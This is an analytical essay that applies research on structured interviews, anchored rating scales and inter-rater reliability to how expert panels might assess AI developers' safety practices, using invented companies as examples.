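Several psychologists think the revised estimates are too low. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that the range of scores may have been narrowed even when there are no data on the original applicants. They would estimate the spread of the original applicants' scores from national figures for applicants, reduced somewhat because people who apply for the same job are more alike than applicants in general.

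They also doubt that studies of applicants suffer from more range restriction than studies of employees. A 1984 meta-analysis covering many hiring methods found roughly the same validity in both kinds of study, which would be surprising if range restriction were much heavier in one of them. For interviews, however, Levashina and colleagues report a 2004 meta-analysis in which validity was 0.10 lower on average in studies of applicants. Heavier range restriction could explain the difference, but so could applicants exaggerating because they want the job.

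In a separate critique, Oh, Le and Roth described conditions under which range restriction can matter even among current employees. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, but calculated that this would require the original hiring method to correlate above 0.70 with the interview and the company to have hired no more than one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

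Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, called the revised ranking of hiring methods "flawed and misleading", arguing that a method might rank low only because range restriction had affected it more than other methods. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, replied that most of these objections were unrelated to their principle of leaving out doubtful corrections.

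If range restriction affects both interview formats equally, the dispute changes the level of the estimates but not their order. Applying the old *U* of 1.47 to the new averages would raise them to 0.56 and 0.27. Unequal effects are a more serious threat to the case for structure. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) reanalyzed McDaniel and colleagues' data, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish favorable results and correcting for indirect range restriction. That second correction depends on how reliable the interview scores are, and it raises the estimate more for the less reliable format, usually the unstructured one.

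In rough calculations from McDaniel and colleagues' averages, the indirect correction shrinks structured interviews' lead from 0.11 to 0.06 if the reliability figures describe the people who were hired. If the figures describe all applicants, it puts unstructured interviews ahead. The older studies therefore support structure only weakly. The newer ones support it better, because the same two calculations leave structured interviews ahead by more than 0.2.

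### Why some structured interviews predict so little

Structured interviews also vary widely around the average validity of 0.42. The standard deviation is 0.19, even after Sackett and colleagues allow for chance variation from small samples. The middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66, so about one structured interview in ten has lower validity than the average unstructured one.

Unstructured interviews vary almost as much as structured ones, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the weakest tenth have no validity. If you picked one interview of each format at random, the unstructured one would be the better predictor about one time in six, assuming validities follow a bell curve. An employer who cares more about avoiding a bad result than about the average result might prefer a questionnaire about applicants' backgrounds, scored by which answers went with good performance in the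 past. Its average validity is slightly lower than that of structured interviews, at 0.38, but the bottom of its 80% range is 0.26.

Huffcutt and Murphy's *Structured interviews* suggests several reasons for the spread. One is that employers choose different elements of structure. An interview with a described scale for every question counts as structured, but so does one where the interviewer uses a generic scale at the end. Researchers have hardly studied which combinations work best.

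The wording of a question also affects what it measures. If applicants are asked about a time they dealt with an angry client, some will describe a typical case and others their best one. People's best performance correlates only weakly with their typical performance, so these answers are not comparable. Huffcutt and Murphy advise employers to decide which they want and to say so in the question. An employer interested in best performance could ask for an occasion when the applicant was particularly effective. Someone assessing Larkfield probably wants to know what it usually does, and could ask about its last three releases instead of letting the head of safety pick one.

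Some questions are hard to answer on the spot. To describe a past experience, an applicant has to understand the question, search their memory, choose an experience, recall its details and turn them into a story within a few seconds. People whose jobs seldom produce memorable difficulties will find this harder, however good they are at their work. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest asking a series of small questions that gradually lead to one event, as lawyers do to help witnesses remember. Assessors of a company could send it the questions a day early, though this would also give staff time to polish their answers.

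Interviewers may also mistake speaking skill for competence. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine an excellent tax accountant who seems distant in the interview and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival. Speaking well is part of a salesperson's job, but in an accountant's interview it is mostly a source of error. This could happen at Larkfield, where the head of safety probably presents to boards and journalists, while the engineer who runs the tests may rarely speak to outsiders. If the engineer gives a halting account of a thorough test and the head of safety gives a fluent account of a weak one, the experts could easily rate the weak test higher.

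These explanations are plausible, but nobody has yet worked out how much of the spread each accounts for. Sackett and colleagues add that employers vary in how carefully they design their interviews, and that studies define good performance differently. One study may count only how well people do their own tasks, while another also counts how much they help colleagues.

Interviews also differ in the qualities they try to measure. McDaniel and colleagues wanted to analyze those qualities separately but had too few studies. Levashina and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis in which the correlation between structured interview ratings and job performance ranged from 0.16 for openness to experience to 0.31 for emotional stability. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis of the same question. It covers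 more than 30,000 people, according to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), which reported on the study when it first appeared. Overall, interviews explained about 9% of the differences in job performance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, which lies between the revised averages for unstructured and structured interviews, although the outlet treats it as a failure.

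### Two questions for Larkfield

If Larkfield's assessors asked, "How do you handle dangerous capabilities?", the head of safety could answer by summarizing the 24-page framework, which the assessors have already read. Both types of structured question would make it harder to answer that way.

Past-behavior questions have a slightly better record than situational questions. In two meta-analyses that Levashina and colleagues describe, their validity before corrections was 0.31, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for situational questions. One found a larger difference in complex jobs, where validity was still 0.31 for past-behavior questions but only 0.18 for situational ones. In the other, validity fell from 0.26 in simple jobs to 0.23 in complex ones for situational questions, and from 0.40 to 0.31 for past-behavior questions. Both found past-behavior questions more valid in complex jobs, which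 surely include managing the risks of a frontier model.

A past-behavior question for Larkfield could be:

"Think of the most recent test result that led someone here to argue for delaying a release. Who raised it, who made the decision, and what happened to the release date?"

Asking for the most recent case keeps the head of safety from choosing the most flattering one. The assessors can also plan a follow-up question for everyone they interview, such as "Where is that decision recorded?" Levashina and colleagues recommend neutral follow-ups and think that asking for verification may discourage made-up answers. At Larkfield, this question would expose the missing minutes if the answer involved the board committee.

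The company may never have had such a result. If the head of safety says it has never happened, the assessors should accept the answer. Pressing for an example could lead the head of safety to make one up. They can turn to a situational question instead:

"A launch you have announced to customers is one week away. A new test suggests the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, but the engineers disagree about whether the test is sound. Repeating it would take three weeks, and your main competitor launches on Friday. What do you do, and who has to agree?"

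The announced launch and the competitor restore the dilemma that many later researchers dropped. Without them, almost anybody would say they would repeat the test. The answer is still only a statement of what Larkfield would do. In several studies, situational questions mainly measured applicants' knowledge of the job, while past-behavior questions reflected their experience, which is one reason researchers often recommend using both. A good answer here would show that the head of safety knows who can stop a release and what the framework requires when the evidence is disputed. The engineer who runs the tests should get the same question separately, since the two may name different people.

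## Rating scales with described levels

Asked about the last disputed release, Larkfield's head of safety says that a test result worried the engineers in March, the chief executive heard both sides over a weekend, and the model launched on time with an extra filter. One assessor gives this answer 3 out of 4 because the company took the result seriously. Another gives it 1 because the person who decided also wanted the launch. The assessors agree on the facts but not on what a 3 means. The usual remedy is an anchored scale, which gives an example for each level. Anchored scales have mostly helped in experiments, often modestly, but a plainer scale did better in one recent comparison.

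### Where the examples come from

The psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published the standard method for building these scales in 1963, having developed it with head nurses who had to rate other nurses. People who know the work first agree on the qualities that matter and describe incidents that show each quality at its best, at its worst and in between. A second group gets the incidents without their labels and sorts them back into the qualities. If the sorters can't agree where an incident belongs, the organizers drop it. Smith and Kendall compared this step to checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. Judges then score how good the behavior is in each remaining incident. The organizers drop incidents whose scores vary widely and use the average score to place the rest on the scale.

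Suppose somebody did this for AI developers, and a former safety engineer contributed this incident: "A tester reported a failed test on Thursday. The head of product launched on Friday without replying." Twenty auditors each assign it to the category they think it illustrates. If 17 choose authority to stop a release, the scale's developers keep the incident. If nine choose authority, seven choose the quality of testing and four choose internal communication, they drop it, however damning it is, because raters would take it as an example of three different things.

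Rating scales with described levels are slow to build. One set for supervisors drew on 841 incidents collected from 93 people in seven workshops, and sorting the incidents took further workshops. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* calls such scales time-consuming and expensive to construct, and explores gathering sample answers to interview questions online instead. Nobody has hundreds of incidents about AI developers yet, but a few experts could write examples for one item and have a few others sort them in an afternoon.

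### Halo, leniency and the crowded middle

Halo error occurs when one impression influences all of a rater's ratings. If Larkfield's head of safety is frank and well prepared, an assessor may rate the company highly on security too, even though nobody discussed it. Leniency means rating everyone too high. Raters may also choose the middle of the scale too often, since a 2 out of 4 is easy to defend when they are unsure. Examples of each level could reduce all three errors, because the rater has to find evidence that resembles the chosen level.

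Ordinary labels may cause some of the leniency. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found that the usual labels are more negative than people believe, which pushes ratings toward the high end. An assessor who hesitates to rate a company "poor" may find it easier to choose a level described as "no written rule".

*Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) compared two forms that bosses and subordinates used to rate managers. The older form listed behaviors to rate. The newer one added a definition of each quality and examples of effective and ineffective behavior. The average correlation between ratings of different qualities, such as problem solving and handling conflict, was 0.58 on the older form and 0.40 on the newer one. This suggests a smaller halo effect,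 meaning that raters' overall impressions of a manager influenced the separate ratings less. Ratings on the newer form were also generally slightly lower and more spread out. But the two forms covered different managers in different years, so the added definitions and examples may not explain the whole difference.

Reducing halo also doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. A company that tests its models carefully probably guards them carefully too, and a rater who found no connection between the two would be wrong. Hoffman and colleagues point out that halo and leniency are only weakly related to accuracy, and that the relationship can be positive. They therefore doubt the older research on rating scales, which mostly counted these errors and had convinced many psychologists by 1980 that redesigning a scale achieves little.

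### Anchored scales in experiments

*The Contributions of Job Relevance, Timing, and Rating Scale to the Validity* (Wiesner, 1992) compared interview ratings with later job performance. Ninety social work students each watched one of three videotaped interviews with recently hired welfare caseworkers. Supervisors rated the caseworkers after at least six months in the job. Sixty students saw interviews with past-behavior questions. They scored the answers using either a guide with sample answers or a plain scale from 1 to 5. They gave their scores either after each answer or at the end, from notes.

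| When students scored | Scale | Inter-rater reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each answer | Sample answers | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| After each answer | Plain | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| At the end | Sample answers | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| At the end | Plain | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Sample answers made little difference to reliability when the students scored immediately, but a large difference when they waited. The students seem to have been unable to score reliably from memory with the plain scale. However, each row rests on only 15 students and three caseworkers, and the figures are rough. In the last row, a reliability of 0.03 should limit validity to √0.03, or 0.17, yet the measured validity is 0.36. The guide's effect on reliability was statistically significant, but its effect on validity was not. Wiesner advises paying attention to the order of the results rather than their size.

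The other 30 students saw vague questions, such as one about the applicant's strengths, and their scores predicted almost nothing. Wiesner did not write sample answers for these questions, because nobody can say which answer to "What are your hobbies?" deserves a 4. Difficulty writing the levels may therefore be an early sign of a bad question. The timing result is also useful at Larkfield, where the experts could rate each answer during the interview instead of rating everything on the third evening.

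A larger body of evidence gives a smaller effect. In a 2002 meta-analysis by Taylor and Small, which Levashina and colleagues summarize, past-behavior interviews had a validity of 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without them. Inter-rater reliability was 0.77 and 0.73. Better agreement can't account for much of the gain in validity, since raising reliability from 0.73 to 0.77 should lift a validity of 0.26 only to about 0.27:

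0.26 × √(0.77 / 0.73) = 0.267

One explanation Levashina and colleagues offer is that the examples directed interviewers toward what matters in the job. Employers who wrote examples may also have written better questions. The meta-analysis compares different interviews, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Levashina and colleagues also describe two experiments relevant to scale design. In one, by Maurer, people who knew the job were no better at rating than people who didn't, as long as both used anchored scales. In the other, by Reilly and colleagues, an applicant's disability influenced ratings least when all five points on the scale had a description. Describing only the top and bottom points reduced this influence less.

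Schneider, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment*, found instead that a general scale was more reliable than a detailed one. Eighty medical students in Bern did four-minute ultrasound tasks while two assessors watched. One assessor used a detailed scale written for that task, and the other used the same brief prompts for every task. Both scales covered the same five areas, including how students handled the probe and explained the image. Students' performance accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the general scale and 47% on the detailed one. The general scale would need 10 tasks to reach the usual reliability standard for important exams, and the detailed scale would need 13. The detailed scale was also slightly more lenient, with an average mark of 78% against 75%.

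Marks for the five areas were more consistent with one another on the general scale, which Schneider and colleagues count in its favor. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, but they think the effect was small because the general scale also did better on their other measure. They did not compare either scale with a later outcome, so the study can't show which is more valid.

It probably helped the general scale that all the assessors had practiced on the same training videos and, as Schneider and colleagues note, shared a fairly uniform idea of a good ultrasound examination. Experts on AI safety don't share such an idea of a good release decision, so written descriptions of each level should help more there. This is an inference, because nobody has compared the two kinds of scale on AI developers.

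The purpose of the rating may matter too. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* reports two experiments whose results supported evaluative scales for administrative decisions and descriptive scales for helping people develop. An insurer setting a price is closer to making an administrative decision, while Larkfield's safety team, looking for what to fix, is closer to using the rating for development.

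### Practicing on the same cases

Raters can also learn a common standard from shared examples. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains the levels, everyone scores the same practice case, and the group compares its scores with the experts' score.

Hoffman and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 151 students who rated managers in two filmed meetings. One group had a form with examples of good and bad performance. A second had the form without the examples but got 45 minutes of training, and a third had neither the examples nor this training. The researchers measured accuracy against the ratings of three experienced assessors. Compared with the third group, the examples explained about 18% of the variation in accuracy and the training about 19%. Training did better on one measure, how close the overall level of the ratings came to that of the assessors. No group got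 both, so the experiment doesn't show whether training adds anything to a good scale.

Even very short training can change how people use a scale. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) showed an 11-minute video to some of 75 public health professors. The video explained the levels of the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses for grant proposals and worked through sample proposals. The professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions. Those who had seen the video chose the right score 74% of the time and had an inter-rater reliability of 0.89, compared with 35% and 0.61 for the rest. Without the video, reviewers were too generous to the weaker proposals. Experience did not substitute for the training, even though the experienced reviewers had served on an average of 19 panels.

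The test was easy because the four descriptions came word for word from the scale's definitions. Sattler and colleagues call their results a probable best case and cite reliabilities of 0.2 to 0.4 for full proposals. Results from real reviewing are less encouraging. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* found that reviewers who received individual feedback agreed no more than those who received a general report. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which a self-taught course helped reviewers find more errors, but the benefit faded. In *Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy*, Weitz, Vinzentius and colleagues report that earlier work on assessments of medical skills showed little or no effect from such training.

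The content of the training probably matters. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) reports that teaching raters the standards improves accuracy more than warning them about errors, and that such warnings can introduce new biases. For example, a rater warned about leniency may mark everyone down.

Fading is a smaller problem when the assessment lasts three days. On the first morning, Larkfield's experts could spend an hour separately scoring a few extracts from old dossiers and then argue about the differences in their scores.

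### Five levels for a whole organization

Software engineers have long used a scale with described levels to rate organizations. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing the Capability Maturity Model in the late 1980s to help the US Department of Defense judge its software contractors.

| Level | What the organization does |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Work depends on individuals, and success is hard to repeat |
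| 2. Repeatable | Projects plan and track their work and can repeat earlier successes |
| 3. Defined | The whole organization uses a documented standard process |
| 4. Managed | It measures its process and products and controls them with the data |
| 5. Optimizing | It uses the data to find the causes of defects and improve the process |

These one-line descriptions are summaries. The 1993 version set out requirements in 18 areas, such as project planning and peer review. To reach a level, an organization had to meet all the requirements of that level and every level below it. A company with excellent measurements could therefore remain at a low level if it neglected one basic practice.

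A company earns a higher level by making its work more predictable, standardized and measured. These qualities are close to safety maturity, but a company can also be consistent at something useless. If Larkfield ran the same weak test before every release, tracked the results and steadily made the test faster, it could reach a higher level without ever detecting a dangerous capability.

Projects learn to repeat a practice at level 2 before the organization makes it a documented standard at level 3. Larkfield has a written standard for board review but no proof that anyone follows it, so a strict appraiser would not count that as level 3.

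### The same evidence on two scales

SaferAI's generic levels include 25% for "partially addressed" and 75% for "well addressed" with substantial detail. The higher levels also refer to how thorough the implementation appears, which raters had to infer from the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave six of the twelve companies 75% on protocols for deciding whether a model may proceed, for clear criteria that include who decides and on what basis.

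Levels written for one item can ask for something more definite. The scale below completes the one sketched earlier for stopping a release.

**Who can stop a release, and has anyone ever done it?**

| Level | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody the assessors ask can name a person or group with the power to stop a release. |
| 1 | Staff name someone, but no written rule gives that person the power, or different staff name different people. |
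| 2 | A written rule names a person or group and staff know it, but they report to the head of product, or the company cannot show that they reviewed the latest release. |
| 3 | The named person or group is outside the product side, and a dated record shows that they reviewed the latest release before launch. No record shows that they have ever held one back. |
| 4 | As for level 3, but a dated record also shows that they delayed, restricted or canceled a release, and why. |

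Under this scale, a person who can only give advice doesn't count. OpenAI's framework, for example, gives a safety advisory group a detailed role, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leadership can decide without it. The raters would have to look at the leadership's power instead.

Larkfield gets a 2 because its policy names the board committee but nobody can produce the minutes. The weekend in March doesn't raise the score, because the policy names the committee rather than the chief executive.

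Now take two other invented companies. Norvale's framework contains this passage:

> The Release Safety Board, chaired by an independent director, must approve every release, and management cannot overrule its decisions. The board reviews capability tests, safeguards and remaining risks, and can delay or cancel a release at any stage.

Staff all know about the Board, but when the assessors ask for its latest decision, Norvale sends them the same passage again.

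Tern's policy has one sentence on the subject, "The head of security signs off on releases", and everyone there knows it. The head of security reports to the chief executive. The log for Tern's latest release reads:

> On May 11, the launch was moved from May 14 to May 29. The head of security had refused to sign because nobody had rerun the misuse tests on the final model. On May 27, the tests were rerun and the head of security signed.

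| Company | Generic levels | Levels for this item |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale | 75%, "well addressed" | 2 out of 4 |
| Tern | 25%, "partially addressed" | 4 out of 4 |

The generic ratings are reasonable if the rater judges by the amount of detail. Another rater might decide that Tern's log shows thorough implementation and give it 75% as well, and the two could not settle their disagreement from the generic wording. On the specific scale, both would have to look for a dated record. These extracts are deliberately extreme, and many real companies would probably get similar ratings on both scales.

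### Paper and practice

Anchors tend to cover what is easy to describe. An example about committees is quick to write and check, because a framework either names a committee or doesn't. Good judgment under commercial pressure is much harder to describe. A scale built from convenient examples could therefore give Norvale top marks.

Levels 3 and 4 are one answer to this objection, because a developer cannot earn them with a policy document alone. Appraisers of software companies adopted a similar safeguard under the successor to the Capability Maturity Model. They looked for products of the work and also asked staff how they did it. At Larkfield, the assessors could ask for the release record and then separately ask the engineer what happened that week.

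Because a score above 3 requires evidence of use, a young company that has never had a reason to stop a release can't get one, however sound its arrangements are. That drawback seems acceptable if readers understand that only a 4 means the power to stop a release has been tested. A rehearsal could supply some evidence in the meantime. Stelling and colleagues report that NVIDIA commits in its framework to "regular safety drills" to test its emergency plans.

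Specific levels can also be hard to apply to a case. Hoffman and colleagues cite older research in which raters had trouble matching what they saw to the examples, or found that two examples described the same person. A company whose safety officer delayed a launch last year but skipped the latest review would match parts of levels 2 and 4. The organizers could tell raters to choose the lower level in such a case and record the delay in a note.

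The scale also doesn't measure the quality of the misuse tests that Tern's head of security insisted on. Test quality needs its own item and a rater who knows enough about testing to score it.

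## How many raters, and how many short looks

Every expert makes some errors, even with a good scale, but Larkfield's organizers have three experts and can average some of those errors away. All three could read the same dossier and sit in on the same two interviews, or each could examine different evidence. Experts who see the same evidence will agree more, but research on interviews suggests that their average score will be less reliable than if each had seen different evidence.

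### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases to which two raters give the same score, but it can be badly misleading. In this invented example, two experts rate five developers from 0 to 4 on two items.

| Developer | Stopping a release, expert 1 | Stopping a release, expert 2 | Internal audit, expert 1 | Internal audit, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
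| W | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

On stopping a release, the experts give the same score to only 40% of the developers but rank them in a similar order. On internal audit, they give the same score to 60%, but all of those shared scores are zeros. Each expert gives a point to one developer on internal audit, and they choose different developers.

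The usual measure of inter-rater reliability is the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the developers instead of from the raters' disagreements. With two raters, take each developer's two scores and calculate both their sum and their difference. If the raters agree, the sums vary a lot from one developer to the next and the differences hardly vary:

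intraclass correlation = (variance of sums − variance of differences) / (variance of sums + variance of differences)

For stopping a release, the two variances are 7.7 and 0.7, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.83. For internal audit they are 0.3 and 0.5, which gives −0.25. An estimate from a few cases can be negative even though true reliability can't, and this one means the raters showed no sign of a shared view on internal audit.

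This version of the formula leaves out harshness that a rater applies equally to every company. Another version counts that harshness as error, and organizers should use that version if they compare scores with a fixed pass mark or if different experts rate different companies.

Many real items look like the audit columns. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of their twelve companies 0% on internal audit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%. Two people who answered "yes" at random 17% of the time would agree on 72% of such ratings:

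0.17² + 0.83² = 0.72

### The same interview or separate ones

Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2013), in *Employment Interview Reliability*, combined 125 reliability coefficients covering 32,428 people. Mean reliability was 0.74 when a panel of interviewers sat in the same interview and 0.44 when they interviewed the applicant separately.

Three kinds of error explain the gap. Interviewers may score the same answer differently (conspect error). An applicant may misunderstand a question or forget the best example (random response error). An applicant may also have slept badly, which affects the whole occasion (transient error).

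Conspect error is the only one of the three errors that makes panel members disagree. They all hear the same muddled answer from the same tired applicant, so the other two errors shift their scores in the same direction and look like agreement. Separate interviews reveal all three. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (2018), a review of medical school admissions, therefore includes only reliability figures that show how far a score would hold up if the applicant repeated the whole interview. For traditional interviews, those figures averaged 0.42.

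Huffcutt and colleagues also found that highly structured interviews were less reliable than expected when different interviewers conducted them separately. They left the reason to future research. One possibility is that fixed questions and scales reduce only the errors that interviewers make. An applicant may still answer differently in each interview, for instance by remembering a better example in the second.

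Structure does seem to help, though. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) analyzed 111 reliability coefficients from job interviews. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) reports that they found an average of 0.59 for highly structured separate interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones. Reliability varied with interviewer training and with how far employers standardized the questions, the evaluation of answers and the combining of ratings. Standard questions made more difference in separate interviews, presumably because a panel hears the same questions anyway. Making several ratings helped when a formula combined them, but there was no evidence that it helped when interviewers combined them in their heads.

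Conway and colleagues also estimated that validity could not exceed 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. The square roots of the two averages are higher, at 0.77 and 0.61, so these limits must reflect more error than the averages do.

Reliability also depends on how much the cases differ. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt point out that the figure for unstructured interviews comes from people the employers had already hired, who are relatively alike. They estimate that it would be 0.71 among all applicants, who would be easier to tell apart even though the interviewers were no better at their job. Likewise, experts will look more reliable when they rate twelve developers of very different quality than when they rate only the three leaders.

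### Adding experts

If one rater's reliability is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Reliability rises from 0.44 with one separate interviewer to 0.70 with three (1.32 / 1.88) and 0.85 with seven (3.08 / 3.64). The gains shrink quickly, from 0.17 for the second interviewer to 0.02 for the seventh.

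The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Experts who read the same dossier are more like a panel watching one interview. If whoever compiled Larkfield's dossier missed the news story about the safety researcher who quit, all three experts will probably rate the company too high, and nobody will be able to detect the problem from their agreement.

For a rough calculation, suppose dossiers behave like interviews, so that out of every 100 units of variation in one expert's scores, 44 come from real differences between developers, 30 from which evidence happened to be in the dossier, and 26 from the expert. Two experts' scores would then correlate at 0.74 if they share a dossier and at 0.44 if they don't. Averaging their scores reduces the 26 units that come from the experts, but if they share a dossier, it doesn't reduce the 30 that come from the evidence.

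| Number of experts | Apparent reliability, shared dossier | Actual reliability, shared dossier | Reliability, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The second column shows the reliability an organizer would calculate from the experts' agreement. It looks very high for seven experts who shared a dossier, but the average of two experts who each gathered their own evidence is more reliable than the average of any number who shared one.

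The exact figures deserve little weight, since the panel and separate averages come from different studies. The last column is also a best case, because experts who compile their own files on Larkfield will all find the same framework and blog posts. The company wrote most of the available material. The experts could get more independence by interviewing different employees or examining different releases.

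### Could more opinions replace structure?

Structured interviews might predict performance better than unstructured ones only because they are more reliable. If so, an organizer could average a larger number of holistic verdicts instead of using items and scales. Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, tested this idea on four datasets from earlier meta-analyses. They corrected for unreliable scores, in effect dividing each validity by the square root of the reliability. If the idea is right, the two formats should then be equally valid.

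One of the four data sets supported the idea. Structured interviews still did better in another, and unstructured interviews did better in the other two. But Schmidt and Zimmerman also found that the average rating from three or four independent unstructured interviews predicted job performance as well as a structured interview by one interviewer.

A short calculation gives the same answer. If one interview has validity *v*, then:

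validity of the average = *v* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*))

Before correction for range restriction, the older studies gave validities of 0.23 for unstructured interviews and 0.31 for structured ones. With a reliability of 0.37, three unstructured interviews combined have a validity of 0.30, and four have a validity of 0.32.

This is the strongest argument for a panel of holistic graders like the Future of Life Institute's. Seven experts who each weigh the evidence in their own way could, on average, match one expert with a careful scoring guide, and they wouldn't have to agree on a guide. But the institute's reviewers all receive the same evidence, so they are not independent in the way the calculation requires.

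The case also depends on the older studies. Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates are 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones. Starting from 0.19, four unstructured interviews reach only 0.26, and an unlimited number would reach only 0.31. If the revised figures are right, structured interviews capture something about applicants that unstructured ones miss, no matter how many are combined. Larkfield's organizers would do better to give all three experts the same items and scales than to rely on averaging three impressions.

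Averaging several experts' ratings is safer than relying on the expert who seems best. Judge and colleagues describe a study of 62 interviewers whose individual validities ran from −0.10 to 0.65, and they conclude that employers need to select their interviewers carefully. But these interviewers had conducted only about 25 interviews each. If all of them had been equally good, with a true validity of 0.28, chance alone would still have spread their results from about −0.2 to nearly 0.7. The study therefore can't show that the interviewers with the highest validities were more skilled rather than luckier. Experts on AI safety have even shorter records of checked predictions, so it would be even harder to tell which of them is best.

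### Many short interviews

Medical schools have gone furthest in dividing an assessment into independent pieces. In a multiple mini-interview, applicants move through a series of short stations with different raters. An applicant might break bad news to an actor at one station and discuss an ethical dilemma at the next. An applicant who starts badly loses marks at the first station, but the raters at the next one don't know that.

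*Cutting costs of multiple mini-interviews* (Hissbach, Sehner and colleagues, 2014) describes two rounds of admissions at Hamburg's medical school. In 2009, 12 five-minute stations with an average of 2.3 raters each gave a reliability of 0.75. A year later, the school used nine stations and slightly fewer raters per station, with a reliability of 0.76. Between rounds, it refined the four stations that had worked best, replaced the rest with five new ones, added examples of good, middling and poor behavior to the scales, and doubled rater training to four hours. Interviewers no longer rated applicants, because they had found it too hard to do both jobs at once. The cost per applicant fell from $915 to $495.

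Hissbach and colleagues also measured where the scores came from. In 2010, only 20% of the variation in single ratings reflected consistent differences between applicants, after an adjustment for harsh raters. Another 36% arose because applicants did better at some stations than at others, and 45% came from raters' individual tastes and other error. The reliability of the whole circuit follows from these three variances:

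reliability = applicants / (applicants + applicant-by-station / number of stations + remaining error / number of ratings)

= 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.38 / 9 + 0.48 / 19.5) = 0.76

The formula gives 0.80 for 16 stations with one rater at each, but only 0.34 for 16 raters at a single station, because adding raters at one station doesn't show how the applicant would have done at others.

*Reliability of Multiple Mini-Interviews and traditional interviews within and between institutions* (Jerant, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) compared five California medical schools that interviewed 4,993 people. Two schools used ten-minute stations, and reliability was 0.68 at the school with ten stations and 0.60 at the school with seven. The other three schools gave each applicant two unstructured interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, and the combined reliability of the two interviews was 0.13, 0.40 and 0.61 at the three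 schools.

The mini-interviews were more reliable because there were more of them, in roughly the same total time, not because each station was more reliable than a long interview. Working backward with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.18 for a single station at both schools. Two of the three traditional schools had higher reliability with a single long interview.

Some applicants interviewed at more than one of the five schools, so Jerant and colleagues could also check whether different schools gave the same applicant similar scores. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the mini-interview schools and 0.27 among the traditional ones. Jerant and colleagues suggest that the traditional schools may have been looking for different kinds of student, which would lower their correlation even if the interviewers made no errors.

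Reading the same application beforehand did not guarantee agreement either. Interviewers at two of the traditional schools did this, and they agreed less with one another than those at the third, who read the application only after submitting their ratings. The schools also used different rating scales, so reading the application first may not be the reason.

Some reliability figures for mini-interviews seem too high. *Reliability and acceptability of a five-station multiple mini-interview model* reports a value above 0.9 from five stations. It cites earlier studies that reached only 0.67 to 0.85 with 8 to 12 stations. Its own figure is for candidates "within station", so it probably describes how well people watching the same performance agreed. With Hamburg's 2010 variances, five stations with one rater each would have a reliability of 0.55.

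There is less evidence on validity. *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre* cites moderate correlations between mini-interview scores and students' later clinical exam results. *Best practices for interviewing applicants for medical school admissions*, a systematic review, also finds that mini-interviews predict exam results, but most of its findings rest on single studies.

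### Dividing the hours at Larkfield

Each of Larkfield's experts has two hours for interviews. If all three attend the same two one-hour interviews, they get two conversations and six ratings. If they split up and each hold four half-hour conversations on different subjects, they get 12 conversations and 12 ratings. With Hamburg's variances, the first plan would have a reliability of 0.44 and the second 0.75.

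The second plan takes no more of the experts' time, but it would take six hours of Larkfield's staff time instead of two. Nobody has tested whether a company's answers vary between subjects as much as an applicant's performance varies between stations, so the gain could be smaller. Half an hour may also be too short to hear about a disputed release and look at the record.

Another drawback of splitting up is that the engineer and the head of safety might give different accounts of the same release without any one expert hearing both. The experts should compare notes, but only after each has submitted ratings.

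Organizers who assess several developers should also have each expert cover the same subjects for every developer. Hamburg's raters stayed at one station all day, so a harsh rater was harsh to everyone on that circuit. *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure* (Huffcutt, 1992) found that job interviews had higher validity when the same interviewer or panel saw all the applicants.

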